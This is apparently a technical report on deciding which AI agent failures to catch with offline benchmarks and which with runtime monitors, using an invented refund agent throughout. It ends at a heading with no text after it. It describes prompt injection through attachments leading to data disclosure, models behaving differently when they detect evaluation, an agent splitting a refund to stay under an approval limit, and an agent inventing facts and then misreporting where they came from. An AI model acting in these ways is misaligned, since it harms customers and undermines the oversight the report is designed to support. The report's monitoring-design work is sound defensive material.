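# Deciding which AI agent failures to test in offline benchmarks and which to monitor at runtime

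## What offline benchmarks and runtime monitors each observe

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that read or change things outside it, such as a customer database, a payment system or a mailbox. Its mistakes therefore have direct consequences, such as money leaving an account or a record being deleted. Before release, a team can look for such failures by running the agent on an offline benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that the team grades away from real users. During use, it can attach a runtime monitor, a check on real runs that records or reports suspected failures and in some designs stops them. Both take money and attention, and some failures show up in only one of the two, so the team has to choose which failures to look for with each. That choice depends largely on what information is available to a check when it runs.

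### The refund agent

The discussion below uses one invented example throughout, an online shop's agent that handles refund requests. The agent handles 50,000 sessions a month and makes six tool calls in a typical session, or about 300,000 calls a month. Two of its tools only read data, fetching orders and the shop's refund policy, while the other two make changes by issuing refunds and sending email. No employee approves a refund before it goes out.

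IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, says there is no agreed definition of an agent. It instead identifies agents by common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over multiple steps. It also separates what an agent is allowed to do from how freely the agent decides when to do it. The refund agent is allowed to do only a few things, but it has considerable freedom to decide when to do them.

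Each run of the agent leaves a trace, which is the record of its messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. For the refund agent, the trace contains the customer's complaint, the six calls with their arguments and results, and the closing message. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide Anthropic published in January 2026, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. An agent can write "your refund is on its way" without having issued one, and only the shop's ledger would show that the payment is missing. Traces can also be incomplete, because current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records that companies need for monitoring, as *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* found. That paper is by Partnership on AI, which brings together industry, academia and civil society.

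An offline benchmark for this agent might consist of 200 made-up refund requests, run against a copy of the shop's database. Each run is scored by a grader, which can be a few lines of code, another AI model with a list of criteria, or a person. One worked example in Anthropic's guide grades a refund using both code and a model. The code checks whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent a confirmation. The model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

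A benchmark score depends on the graders as well as the agent. Many graders need a reference answer, the known correct result for a task, such as "refund $40, for the kettle only", and the person who writes it can get it wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the public benchmark CORE-Bench. The grader had marked 96.12 as an error because the reference answer was 96.124991…, and some task descriptions were ambiguous. After researchers fixed these faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

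A runtime monitor for the refund agent could be a nightly job that lists every session in which the refund exceeded the price of the item. A check that sits between the agent and the payment system and can hold or alter a refund before it takes effect is a guard. The same code can often run both in offline tests and in production. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built on language models, proposes logging in production the same checks that a team runs before release, such as whether an output is in valid format. A grader that needs a reference answer is harder to reuse in production, because nobody has written a reference answer for a new customer request.

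### One session, before, during and after

Suppose a customer bought a kettle for $40 and a coffee grinder for $90 in a single order. The kettle arrived cracked, and she asks for her money back on it. The agent lists her recent orders, opens the right one, reads the policy, issues a refund, reads the order again to confirm the refund has posted, and emails her. In the fourth call, the agent refunds $130 for both items instead of $40 for the kettle.

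In *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods that audit agents, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the evidence into three states called PRE, LIVE and POST. They argue that each state determines which questions an auditor can ask.

Before the run, a reviewer can examine only the agent's instructions, tools and permissions. Zhao and colleagues ask whether the agent, in this state, has more power than its task requires. It does if the refund tool accepts any amount for any order. Fixing this before the run prevents more failures than a later fix would, because removing a permission rules out every failure that depends on it. But permissions can't prevent every wrong refund. A cap at the value of the order would stop a refund of $5,000 but allow one of $130, even if that refund was a mistake. It is also hard to establish what a task requires. For one of their sources, Zhao and colleagues counted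 a permission as excessive if the agent had not used it in a recorded run, but they acknowledge that the agent might need it in other runs.

During the run, the check has access only to the trace so far. After three calls, the trace contains the request, both prices and the policy, and nothing in it is wrong yet. The error appears in the arguments of the fourth call. A guard that reads those arguments before they reach the payment system can still prevent the loss, provided it can work out which item the customer meant from her free-text complaint, since no database field contains that information. Zhao and colleagues ask whether a run in this state is heading for failure and, separately, whether a fault is happening right now. Both judgments have to be made without too many false alarms, and how well existing methods make them varies a lot with the kind of agent.

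Once the fourth call goes through, there is little left to prevent in this session. Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, lists financial transactions and sent communications among an agent's irreversible actions. The shop could ask for its $90 back but might not get it.

After the run, the whole trace is available, and an auditor can determine whether the run failed, at which step, and what kind of fault occurred. These findings come too late for this customer's refund but in time for next month's 50,000 sessions. Sometimes the outcome is available too. The ledger shows immediately that $130 went out, but not whether that was the right amount. Complaints are more likely to reveal underpayments than overpayments, because a customer who received too little will write in within days, while one who received $90 too much has no reason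 to.

An offline benchmark takes place before release, but it doesn't fit neatly into "before the run" because its tasks produce complete traces of practice sessions. A grader can read a whole trace, inspect the copied database and compare both with a reference answer. This usually gives better evidence about each session than production does, but the benchmark covers only sessions that the team thought of.

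### Real use against known answers

Anthropic's guide compares six ways to learn how an agent performs, including A/B tests, user feedback and human review of transcripts. The two most relevant here are automated evaluations, which this report calls offline benchmarks, and production monitoring. Offline benchmarks are reproducible, affect no users and can run on every code change. However, they take effort to build and maintain, and they can create false confidence if their tasks don't match real usage. Production monitoring shows what users actually do and reveals problems that synthetic tasks miss, but its signals are noisy and the team learns of problems only after they reach users.

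Anthropic lists "ground truth" both as a strength of production monitoring and as something it lacks, using the phrase in two senses. Production traces record how the agent behaved, but not how it should have behaved. The shop's log shows that the agent paid $130, but only a person or another model reading the complaint can establish that it owed $40.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes much the same division. Tests before deployment mostly take place in controlled environments, which leave out the variety of real use, and a model can respond differently to the same input on another day. Some models have even detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests. In production, labels for the data are often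 late, expensive or impossible to get. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, which makes it a good guide to what practitioners find difficult. Neither it nor Anthropic's guide, which is based on the company's own work and that of its customers, measures how often a benchmark misleads a team.

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, recommends running a small, hand-picked test set before each release, often with a hundred examples or more, and grading with simple code where possible. For production, it suggests sampling live traces and relying more on AI models as judges, because live traces lack reference answers and these models can grade without them. AI judges cost more than code and need checking against human judgment.

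### Recording, alerting and blocking

Anthropic's complaint that monitoring is reactive applies to monitors that only record what an agent does. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a paper on predicting agent failures, compares a recorded trace to an aircraft's black box, which helps investigators afterwards, and contrasts it with a cockpit alarm, which warns pilots while there is still time to act.

For the refund agent, a monitor that records would log each refund next to the item price for someone to read later. A monitor that alerts would message a supervisor when the two figures differ. Unless the agent waits for a reply, the alert often comes too late to prevent the refund, because the agent goes from reading the policy to paying the customer in seconds. A monitor that blocks, called a guard, holds the call until the amount passes a check or a person decides. IMDA's framework ties the choice to risk,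 so a lower-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a higher-priority one may justify halting the agent until a human has looked.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a working monitor that mixes these designs. Its three layers read the trace without calling another model. One makes the agent abstain from answering after a second tool or format error, another makes it abstain if its answer contains a number that appears in none of its tool results, and the third only logs words that express uncertainty. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, the monitor made the agent abstain in 33.5% of cases, and the share of wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

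Abstaining at random would have produced most of that gain because, as the paper points out, any abstention lowers the number of wrong answers. Discarding a random 33.5% of tasks would have brought the share down to about 37% (55.8 × 0.665), so the monitor's skill in choosing which tasks to discard accounts for roughly four of the 23 points. Blocking can even do net harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that failure predictors with high offline accuracy could lower an agent's performance by up to 26 percentage points when allowed to intervene.

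### Counting a check's mistakes

So a count of the failures that a check stopped is not enough to judge it. Suppose a monitor flags refund-agent sessions in which it suspects an overpayment, and suppose (unrealistically) that the shop knows the truth about every session in a month:

| | Overpaid | Not overpaid | All sessions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 400 | 990 | 1,390 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 48,510 | 48,610 |
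| All sessions | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the check flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The 100 it misses are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the check flags, here 990 of 49,500, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are real failures, here 400 of 1,390, or 29%. People regularly confuse the false-positive rate with precision. A monitor can correctly pass 98% of harmless sessions and still have mostly false flags, because harmless sessions are so common.

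Precision therefore depends on how rare the failure is. If only 50 sessions a month contained an overpayment, the same monitor, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would flag 40 of them along with 999 harmless sessions, for a precision below 4%. On a benchmark with 100 bad sessions and 100 good ones, it would flag 80 bad sessions and 2 good ones, for a precision of 98%. A team that expects 98% precision in production will badly underestimate the number of false alarms.

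The number of false alarms also depends on whether a check's false-positive rate applies per session or per tool call. A 2% rate per session produces about 1,000 false alarms a month, while a 2% rate per tool call, over 300,000 calls, produces about 6,000.

In real use, the shop would not have the whole table. Reviewers who read the flagged sessions can fill in the top row and so estimate precision. Estimating recall also requires knowing how many overpayments nobody flagged, and here those 100 are scattered among 48,610 sessions. The usual remedy is to have people review a random sample of unflagged sessions, called an audit sample. With these numbers, reviewing 500 would find one missed overpayment on average. In a benchmark, the team knows which sessions are bad because it made them, so it can calculate recall directly, but only for the overpayments it thought to include.

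### Guidance in pieces

No single published framework appears to set out which failures to test for in benchmarks and which to monitor at runtime. NIST has covered the two in separate documents. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a January 2026 draft, covers only benchmarks. The draft acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and NIST asks the public when they are more or less useful than other methods, a question close to the one here. The monitoring report by Rao and colleagues describes best practices, and even common terminology, in that field as nascent.

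Usable criteria are spread across several sources. Partnership on AI bases the need for real-time detection on the stakes of an action, its reversibility and the powers that the agent's design gives it. hamel.dev bases the decision on whether a check may block on its speed, its cost, and the harm from a false alarm compared with that from a miss. IMDA recommends that organisations prioritise monitoring of high-risk activities such as payments and database changes. Its framework is still changing, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports a revision on 20 May 2026 that added case studies and new practices. The procedure in the following sections combines criteria like these and cites the source of each. The combination has no official standing, and no study has tested it as a whole.

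## Listing an agent's failures in types that can be assigned

Before deciding whether to test for a failure offline or monitor for it at runtime, a team first has to divide the agent's failures into types narrow enough for one decision to fit every case. "The agent got the refund wrong" is too broad, because some wrong refunds are obvious from one number in the refund call, while others show up only when someone compares thousands of sessions. A failure type here is a class of failures with one mechanism, one recognisable sign and one kind of consequence. A failure register lists an agent's types, with the facts a team needs to assign each one. No standard appears to prescribe such a register, so the method below borrows from researchers who classified agent failures for other purposes, mostly debugging.

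### From traces to types

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with traces from the team's own system. A reviewer reads each trace from the first request to the final state and takes free-form notes, without preset categories. The reviewer then groups the notes into roughly five to ten themes that call for different measurements. The same work acknowledges that no controlled study shows this procedure improves an agent, and that the common advice to begin with at least 100 traces is an untested convention.

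One run can contain several mistakes, so reviewers need a rule for which ones to count. For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read the traces of 170 failed agent runs in two passes. They first marked each step where the agent went wrong, with a short description tied to the trace. They then identified the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, notices, opens the right one and then misreads the policy, the misreading is the critical failure. The first pass also matters for a register, because an agent can recover from a mistake after it has already done damage, such as emailing the wrong customer.

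Successful runs are also worth reading, though they make it harder to say what counts as a failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines groups of AI models that debate a question before answering. Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error.

The number of traces to read depends on how rare the failures are. Pitre and colleagues found 26 narrow kinds of failure in 3,211 failed debates, then checked how many would appear in smaller random samples. Samples of 50 contained about 21 of the 26 on average, samples of 200 about 24, and even samples of 2,000 sometimes missed one. The broad categories all appeared within 50 debates. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of code repairs by AI agents, stopped looking for new labels once two consecutive batches of 50 traces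 had produced none.

That rule works for common failures but can miss rare ones. A failure that occurs in one refund session in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in two random batches of 50 (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Reading is also slow. Barke and colleagues spent an average of 20 minutes on each retail customer-service run, although those runs had a median of 36 steps and the refund agent's are shorter. So the register also needs entries from other sources, such as past incidents, published lists of failures and a review of what the agent's tools would let it do.

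### When to split a group, and when to stop

Suppose the notes on the refund agent produce a group called "wrong refund". In one session, the agent refunded $260, although the shop's policy requires it to pass any refund above $200 to an employee. In another, it refunded an item that the policy excludes. In a third, it refunded a customer whom an employee had refunded a minute earlier. The group should be split into three types because, although each error loses the shop money, the mechanisms and signs differ. Code can find the first error by comparing the amount with the limit. Finding the second requires someone who knows how the policy applies, and finding the third requires checking the order again.

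Splitting a failure type further lengthens the register without benefit if the split changes neither the evidence a reviewer needs nor the consequence of the failure. For example, misreading the clause on damaged goods and misreading the clause on late returns are different mistakes, but a reviewer needs the same evidence to find either, and both lead to a wrong payment or a wrong refusal.

Very fine categories are also harder to apply consistently. When three people labelled the same failed debates for Pitre and colleagues, the overlap between their labels was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for narrow ones, on a scale where 1 means identical labels. Agreement also depends on the evidence a failure leaves. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects, found that failures with a concrete trace, such as code that contradicts the report,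 were easier to judge than failures that require assessing the agent's thinking. AI judges also have trouble with fine distinctions. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing systems of several agents, different judge models disagreed about the cause of a failure even with identical inputs and definitions.

A team can test its own categories by having two people label the same traces separately. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of traces on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of traces and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.75. Barke and colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs with nine categories. They wrote a few yes/no questions for each category, such as whether the agent's plan was itself correct, and this method is easy to copy.

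### Why "hallucination" is too broad

"Hallucination" should not be a single type in the register, though many teams would list it as one. An incident at Sentry, which sells software-monitoring tools, shows why. Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026) describes an agent that helped people plan their schedule for a conference. When the author asked for famous speakers, the agent called its only data tool for such questions, which returned the conference's tracks but no speakers. The agent then answered that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage, along with a "founder of Stability AI" who doesn't exist. When asked where Altman's name had come from, it claimed to have taken it from the official conference data.

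The answer looked well founded because the trace listed a tool call, and the error became clear only when someone read the call's output. A simple lookup would have caught it, using code to extract every name in the answer and check whether it appears in the tool output or the speaker database. This check needs no AI judge or reference answer. The author says nobody writes it on the first day, because people think of it only after seeing an agent invent a speaker.

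Now suppose a customer tells the refund agent that her coffee grinder jammed the first time she switched it on. The policy gives full refunds for goods that arrive faulty and none for used goods. The agent decides that the grinder counts as used and refuses the refund. Every fact in its reply appears in her message or in the tool output, so a lookup finds nothing wrong. Only a reference answer from someone who knows how the shop applies its policy would show that the shop owed her a refund.

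People might call both invented information and misread tool output hallucinations, but a check for invented names won't catch misread output. In 39 failed runs of a retail customer-service agent, Barke and colleagues traced one failure to invented information and eight to misread tool output. The sample is small and the model, GPT-4o, is old, but a team with a similar agent that relied only on looking up names would have missed most of these failures.

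Even "misread tool output" may need to be split into narrower types. In one example, the agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, and code could check that number by counting the options in the tool's response. Misreading such a list is therefore a different type of failure from misreading a policy written in prose.

### What each row records

Besides its name, each type in the register has five entries:

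- **Sign:** what a reviewer or a program would see if the failure had happened.
- **Evidence needed:** the information required to recognise the sign, such as one call's arguments, the whole trace, a reference answer or a month of sessions.
- **Estimated rate:** the raw failure rate, meaning how often the agent attempts the failure, counted before any guard acts.
- **Harm:** who loses what when the failure takes effect.
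- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the harm, and how soon they would have to act.

The evidence column is based on Zhao and colleagues' division of evidence into before, during and after a run. Harm and reversibility come from Partnership on AI's criteria for real-time detection. The rate has to reflect how often a failure would happen without guards. Otherwise, a type that a guard stops nine times out of ten would look rare, and the team might remove the guard for that reason.

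Reviewing sessions that led to complaints is a quick way to discover failure types, but it makes those types look more common than they are, so their rates should be estimated from a random sample of sessions. The rates of different types can add up to more than the share of failed sessions, because one session can contain several failures.

### What published taxonomies can supply

A team can check its own list of agent failures for gaps against several published taxonomies. The best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups, which cover system design (such as repeating steps or not knowing when to stop), how agents work together (such as failing to ask for clarification), and checking the result (such as stopping too early or verifying incorrectly).

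MAST's categories are less well tested than the often-cited figure of more than 1,600 traces suggests. People read 150 traces to develop the categories, and in the last round of checks they reached a kappa of 0.88 on just 15 traces. An AI model, which agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.77, then labelled the full dataset of 1,642 traces. Cemri and colleagues say the list isn't exhaustive. It also suits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that three of the modes, including loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own separate context. The refund agent works alone, so modes such as ignoring another agent's input don't apply to it.

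*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces from IT-Bench, a benchmark of IT tasks. In each trace, an agent using one of three models looked for the cause of an outage. Failed runs contained an average of 2.6 failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Some modes were poor signs of failure. Repeated steps, for example, appeared in over 90% of the successful runs with Kimi-K2, because an engineer investigating an outage has good reason to query the same metric again. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which used MAST on the same three models, found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure, appearing in 14% of the successful runs and 66% of the failed ones.

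But Sebin and colleagues list incorrect verification as a fatal flaw in one place and as a recoverable one in another. The label covers any check the agent did badly, whether or not the error affected the result, so its consequences vary. For the refund agent, it could mean failing to notice that a payment had bounced, or misjudging whether an item was eligible. MAST is useful for spotting gaps in a register, but a team needs to split most of its modes before assigning them.

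The taxonomy in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what a register needs. It sorts incorrect tool use into five types: choosing the wrong tool, omitting parameters or giving invalid ones, leaving out a required call, repeating an unsuitable call, and making calls in the wrong order. The researchers used it to classify failures on 580 scenarios, 118 of them about customer service, and built guards against some of the types. Each type is visible in the list of calls. For example, an agent that cancels an order before checking whether the order is eligible has made its calls in the wrong order.

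Failures in the same category can still have different consequences. A date in the wrong format and a refund of $130 instead of $40 are both invalid parameters, but the tool rejects the first and pays out the second. The signs are also clearest when a run can be compared with a known correct sequence of calls. Naik and colleagues wrote one for each scenario and dropped scenarios with several equally good solutions, but real customers will keep producing these. An AI judge agreed with people on whether the run was correct in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but the paper reports no separate test of the five labels.

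The results from Naik and colleagues are a reason to update the rates whenever the model changes. Left-out calls made up about 57% of failures for GPT-5.2 Pro but only 36–39% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Naik and colleagues explain the difference by saying that stronger models leave out calls while weaker ones make wrong calls. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit that explanation, since it was among the lowest scorers but also failed mainly by leaving out calls.

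Both taxonomies describe single runs. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, instead lists seven failure modes of systems in continuous use:

- an early error that later steps build on, so that the result looks coherent;
- a tool that returns old or partial data without reporting an error;
- outputs that become more and more alike;
- different decisions on the same request when it arrives by different routes;
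- a correct decision with a wrong explanation;
- lower quality when the system takes shortcuts under heavy load;
- success on a measured target at the expense of the real goal.

The evidence for this list is weak. Pandey, an independent researcher, describes an example of each mode from production systems but publishes no data from them. His experiments cover four of the seven modes and use synthetic traces. In the experiment on outputs becoming alike, he held accuracy almost constant, so the finding that accuracy failed to reveal the problem follows from the design. Some modes are also too broad to assign, especially the last, which could have almost any mechanism. The list is still useful as a set of questions because it covers failures that leave each individual trace looking normal.

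### The refund agent's seven types

Suppose the shop's team reads 500 randomly chosen sessions, searches its logs and goes through the published lists. It ends up with the register below, in which all the figures are invented.

| Failure type | Sign | Evidence needed | Estimated rate | Harm | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund above the limit without approval | Amount over $200, no approval on file | Refund call, approval records | 20 in 50,000 sessions | Large single losses | Rarely |
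| 2. Wrong decision from misread policy | Decision differs from the correct one | Whole session, reference answer | 10 in 500 | Wrong payment or refusal | Refusals yes, payments rarely |
| 3. Repeated tool calls without progress | Same call and same result three times | Trace so far | 15 in 500 | Delay, computing costs | Mostly |
| 4. Acting on an order status that has since changed | Status at payment differs from status in the trace | Fresh read of the order | 1 in 500 | Double refunds | Rarely |
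| 5. Obeying instructions hidden in an attachment and disclosing another customer's data | Email contains another customer's details | Attachment, email, customer's identity | 0 in 500 | Loss of privacy | No |
| 6. Slow loss of accuracy after a tool changes its output format | Errors increase over weeks | Tool outputs and graded sessions over time | None before a change | Many wrong decisions | Partly |
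| 7. Unequal treatment of like customers | Similar claims get different results across groups | Many comparable sessions | Unknown | Unfair refusals | Partly |

The wording of the third type reflects the IT-Bench result. Its sign requires the same result as well as the same call, because in the kettle session the agent sensibly read the same order before and after the refund. The fifth type is deliberately narrow. If a hidden instruction made the agent issue a refund instead, that failure would need its own row, because the shop would lose money but the customer's privacy would be intact.

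The rates come from different kinds of evidence. Code can search all 50,000 sessions in a month for refunds above the limit, whereas a random sample of 500 would probably have contained none of the 20. The team found no disclosures in its 500 sessions, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 300 sessions a month. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n when a random sample of n sessions contains no cases. It applies only while customers behave as they did during the sample, and an attacker who finds an instruction that works can send it again the next day.

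Reading more individual sessions would not be enough to catch the last two types. If the order tool switches to writing 3 April as 04/03, one warehouse at a time, the agent will misjudge a few more return dates each week, and each decision will look reasonable on its own. Unequal treatment shows only when someone compares similar claims. Pandey describes a system that gave different answers to the same access request depending on whether it came through a web page or directly from another program. Its operators found the problem by sending pairs of equivalent requests. The shop could send two versions of one complaint, one in fluent English and one in broken English.

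## Whether a failure can be recognised while the agent is running

Each type in the failure register has a sign and a list of the evidence needed to see it. The first test for assigning a type is whether the trace so far, together with anything the monitor can look up, contains enough of that evidence to recognise the failure while someone can still prevent the harm. For a wrong refund, the last chance is just before the payment call goes through, and for a leak of customer data, it is just before the email goes out. If a failure type doesn't pass this test, a monitor can still record it afterwards, but no guard can stop it.

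### Rules, answers and patterns

A rule violation can be recognised from a single action. A $260 refund with no approval on file breaks the shop's rule regardless of what the customer wrote or what the agent does next. Code can check the amount and the approval before the refund goes through.

A wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. Nothing in the agent's refusal to refund the jammed coffee grinder shows that the refusal is wrong, and there is no reference answer in production to compare it with. The shop could have a second AI model decide the same case and hold back the refusal if the two disagree, but this helps only if the second model reads the policy better than the agent does, or at least makes different mistakes.

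Some failures consist of several actions that each look normal on their own. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of a $4,800 transfer. One is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest fraud by someone keeping each payment below a reporting threshold. The refund agent could similarly get around its $200 limit by refunding a $390 order in two payments of $195. A monitor that adds up the refunds on each order would catch this, even across sessions, as long as it keeps its totals when a session ends. The paper proposes a framework for this kind of monitoring but leaves testing it to later work, so its examples don't show how common such failures are.

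### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Computer scientists worked out some limits of monitoring long before today's agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider precisely described the security policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. The monitor in his theorem sees every relevant action and halts the program if the next one would break the policy. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* list two conditions on such a monitor: it accepts a run based on that run alone, and it rejects a run based on what has happened so far. A monitor with these limits can enforce only safety properties.

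In this theory, a property is the set of acceptable traces. It is a safety property if every unacceptable trace has a finite prefix that no continuation can make acceptable. Rules of the form "this never happens" are safety properties, because nothing that happens later can undo a violation.

Liveness properties, by contrast, are rules that require something to happen eventually, such as "every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one". A monitor can never detect that such a rule has been broken while the agent is running, because any unfinished run could still go on to satisfy it. After six tool calls without a payment, the seventh might still be the payment, and halting the agent would ensure that the refund is never paid.

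The refund agent's first failure type, a refund above the limit without approval, clearly breaches a safety property. Safety properties can also depend on earlier actions. Basin (2012) gives access rules based on a program's history as an example of policies a monitor can enforce, so the shop could forbid any refund before the agent has opened the order.

For repeated tool calls, the third type, a simple counter can enforce the safety property "never make the same call with the same result three times". But the shop wants the session to reach a decision eventually, which is a liveness property, and the counter only approximates it. The counter may trigger on an agent that has good reason to ask three times, such as one waiting for a slow warehouse system, and it will miss an agent that goes in circles with slightly different search terms.

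The second type of failure is a wrong decision from misread policy. "Never pay a refund that the policy excludes" is also a safety property, because the breach happens at one identifiable call. That isn't enough to make the breach detectable, because the theory applies only if the monitor can tell whether a call breaks the rule. Here, the monitor would have to correctly interpret the same policy that the agent misread.

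Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only halt a run. Later work proved that monitors able to insert or suppress individual actions can enforce some properties beyond safety. If a refund session is about to close without a decision, such a monitor could supply the missing action by opening a ticket for an employee, though it wouldn't recognise the failure any earlier. A monitor can also observe some events that it can't prevent. It can hold the agent's payment, but it can't stop an employee from refunding the same order or a 14-day deadline from passing.

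### Equal treatment and other properties of many runs

Some requirements apply to all of a system's runs taken together, rather than to each run separately. In *Hyperproperties*, a paper first presented in 2008, Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. A system meets the requirement if the set of all its traces is one of the permitted sets. Their examples include service level agreements, such as a promise that the average reply takes under two minutes. One run with a ten-minute reply doesn't by itself break that promise, because the average also depends on the replies in all the other runs.

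The refund agent's seventh failure type, unequal treatment of like customers, cannot be recognised from a single session. Suppose the agent refuses a claim written in broken English. The trace would be the same whether the agent refuses everyone with such a claim or only people who write like this customer. The evidence that would distinguish the two is in other customers' sessions, or in sessions that never took place, such as one with the same complaint in fluent English.

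A monitor can still look for this type of failure by collecting results across sessions. Marín and Chaudhary suggest comparing each group with everyone else using a two-proportion z-test. The usual formula is z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' refusal rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of sessions, and p is the overall refusal rate. Suppose the agent refuses 12% of claims in broken English and 10% of all others. With 200 sessions in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger, z is about 0.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many sessions in each group, z is about 2.8, and chance is an unlikely explanation. By then the agent has refused 240 claims from the smaller group, and the shop still doesn't know which refusals were unfair or whether the two groups made different kinds of claims.

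Clarkson and Schneider's other main example, secure information flow, applies to the fifth type of failure, in which the agent discloses another customer's data. A guard can hold an email that contains an order number from someone else's account. But it can't tell from a single email whether another customer's data influenced the wording in some less obvious way, because that depends on how the email would have read if the data had been different.

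### How early a failing run looks different

These results describe what a monitor could do in principle. CatchBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, measures how well actual methods do with the evidence available before, during and after a run. It contains 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs, and its authors scored 72 methods, including rule-based scanners, statistical detectors and 11 AI judges. The runs come from three collections:

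- 660 runs from tau-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer;
- 376 runs from SWE-Gym, in which agents work on software problems;
- 126 failed runs from Who&When, in which people had marked the decisive mistake.

Most of the results use ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen successful run, counting a tie as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how rare failures are, so it doesn't measure precision. When failures are rare, a method with a good ROC-AUC can still produce mostly false alarms.

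The table shows all nine sets of scores. F1, the measure for configurations, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The trivial method flags every permission in a configuration and guesses at random for runs.

| Stage | Question | Data | Measure | Trivial method | Tested methods |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before | Which permissions exceed the task? | 1,187 configurations | F1 | 0.601 | 0.020–0.695 |
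| During | Will this run fail? | 376 SWE-Gym runs | ROC-AUC, average of four points in the run | 0.483 | 0.534–0.818 |
| During | Will this run fail? | 660 tau-bench runs | ROC-AUC, average of four points in the run | 0.498 | 0.541–0.645 |
| During | Is the agent relying on outdated data? | 82 planted faults | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 0.024 | 0.061–0.122 |
| After | Did the run fail? | 376 SWE-Gym runs | ROC-AUC | 0.483 | 0.319–0.850 |
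| After | Did the run fail? | 660 tau-bench runs | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.490–0.665 |
| After | Which step was the decisive mistake? | 126 Who&When runs | Share of runs with the right first choice | 0.119 | 0.048–0.452 |
| After | Which step contains the planted fault? | 188 runs | Share of runs with the right first choice | 0.032 | 0.000–0.309 |
| After | Which of two planted faults is it? | 166 paired runs | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.566–0.675 |

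The tau-bench rows are the most relevant to the refund agent. Zhao and colleagues scored each method after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the run and set 0.70 as the minimum score for a usable warning. No method reached it at any point. The best score was 0.642 after a quarter of the run and 0.665 with the whole trace, so waiting for more evidence hardly helped. The 95% intervals all stay below 0.70, except for two methods with the whole trace, where they extend to about 0.72.

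These scores cover only early-warning methods that looked at the structure of a run, such as how many steps it had, what kinds of events occurred and which steps depended on which. None of the methods was an AI judge or checked a payment against the shop's rules. The scores are a reason to doubt a general alarm that goes off when a customer-service session looks likely to fail, but they are little help in judging a guard that compares a refund with a limit.

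Even a full trace and the knowledge that the run failed are often not enough to diagnose the failure. The best of the 11 judges, GPT-5.5, named the decisive step in 45% of the 126 Who&When runs, but its lead over the next three was too small to rank them. Zhao and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 outside the main comparison, and both scored 45–50% when the test was repeated. A monitor that has to decide halfway through a session has less information than these judges had.

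### Run length and planted faults

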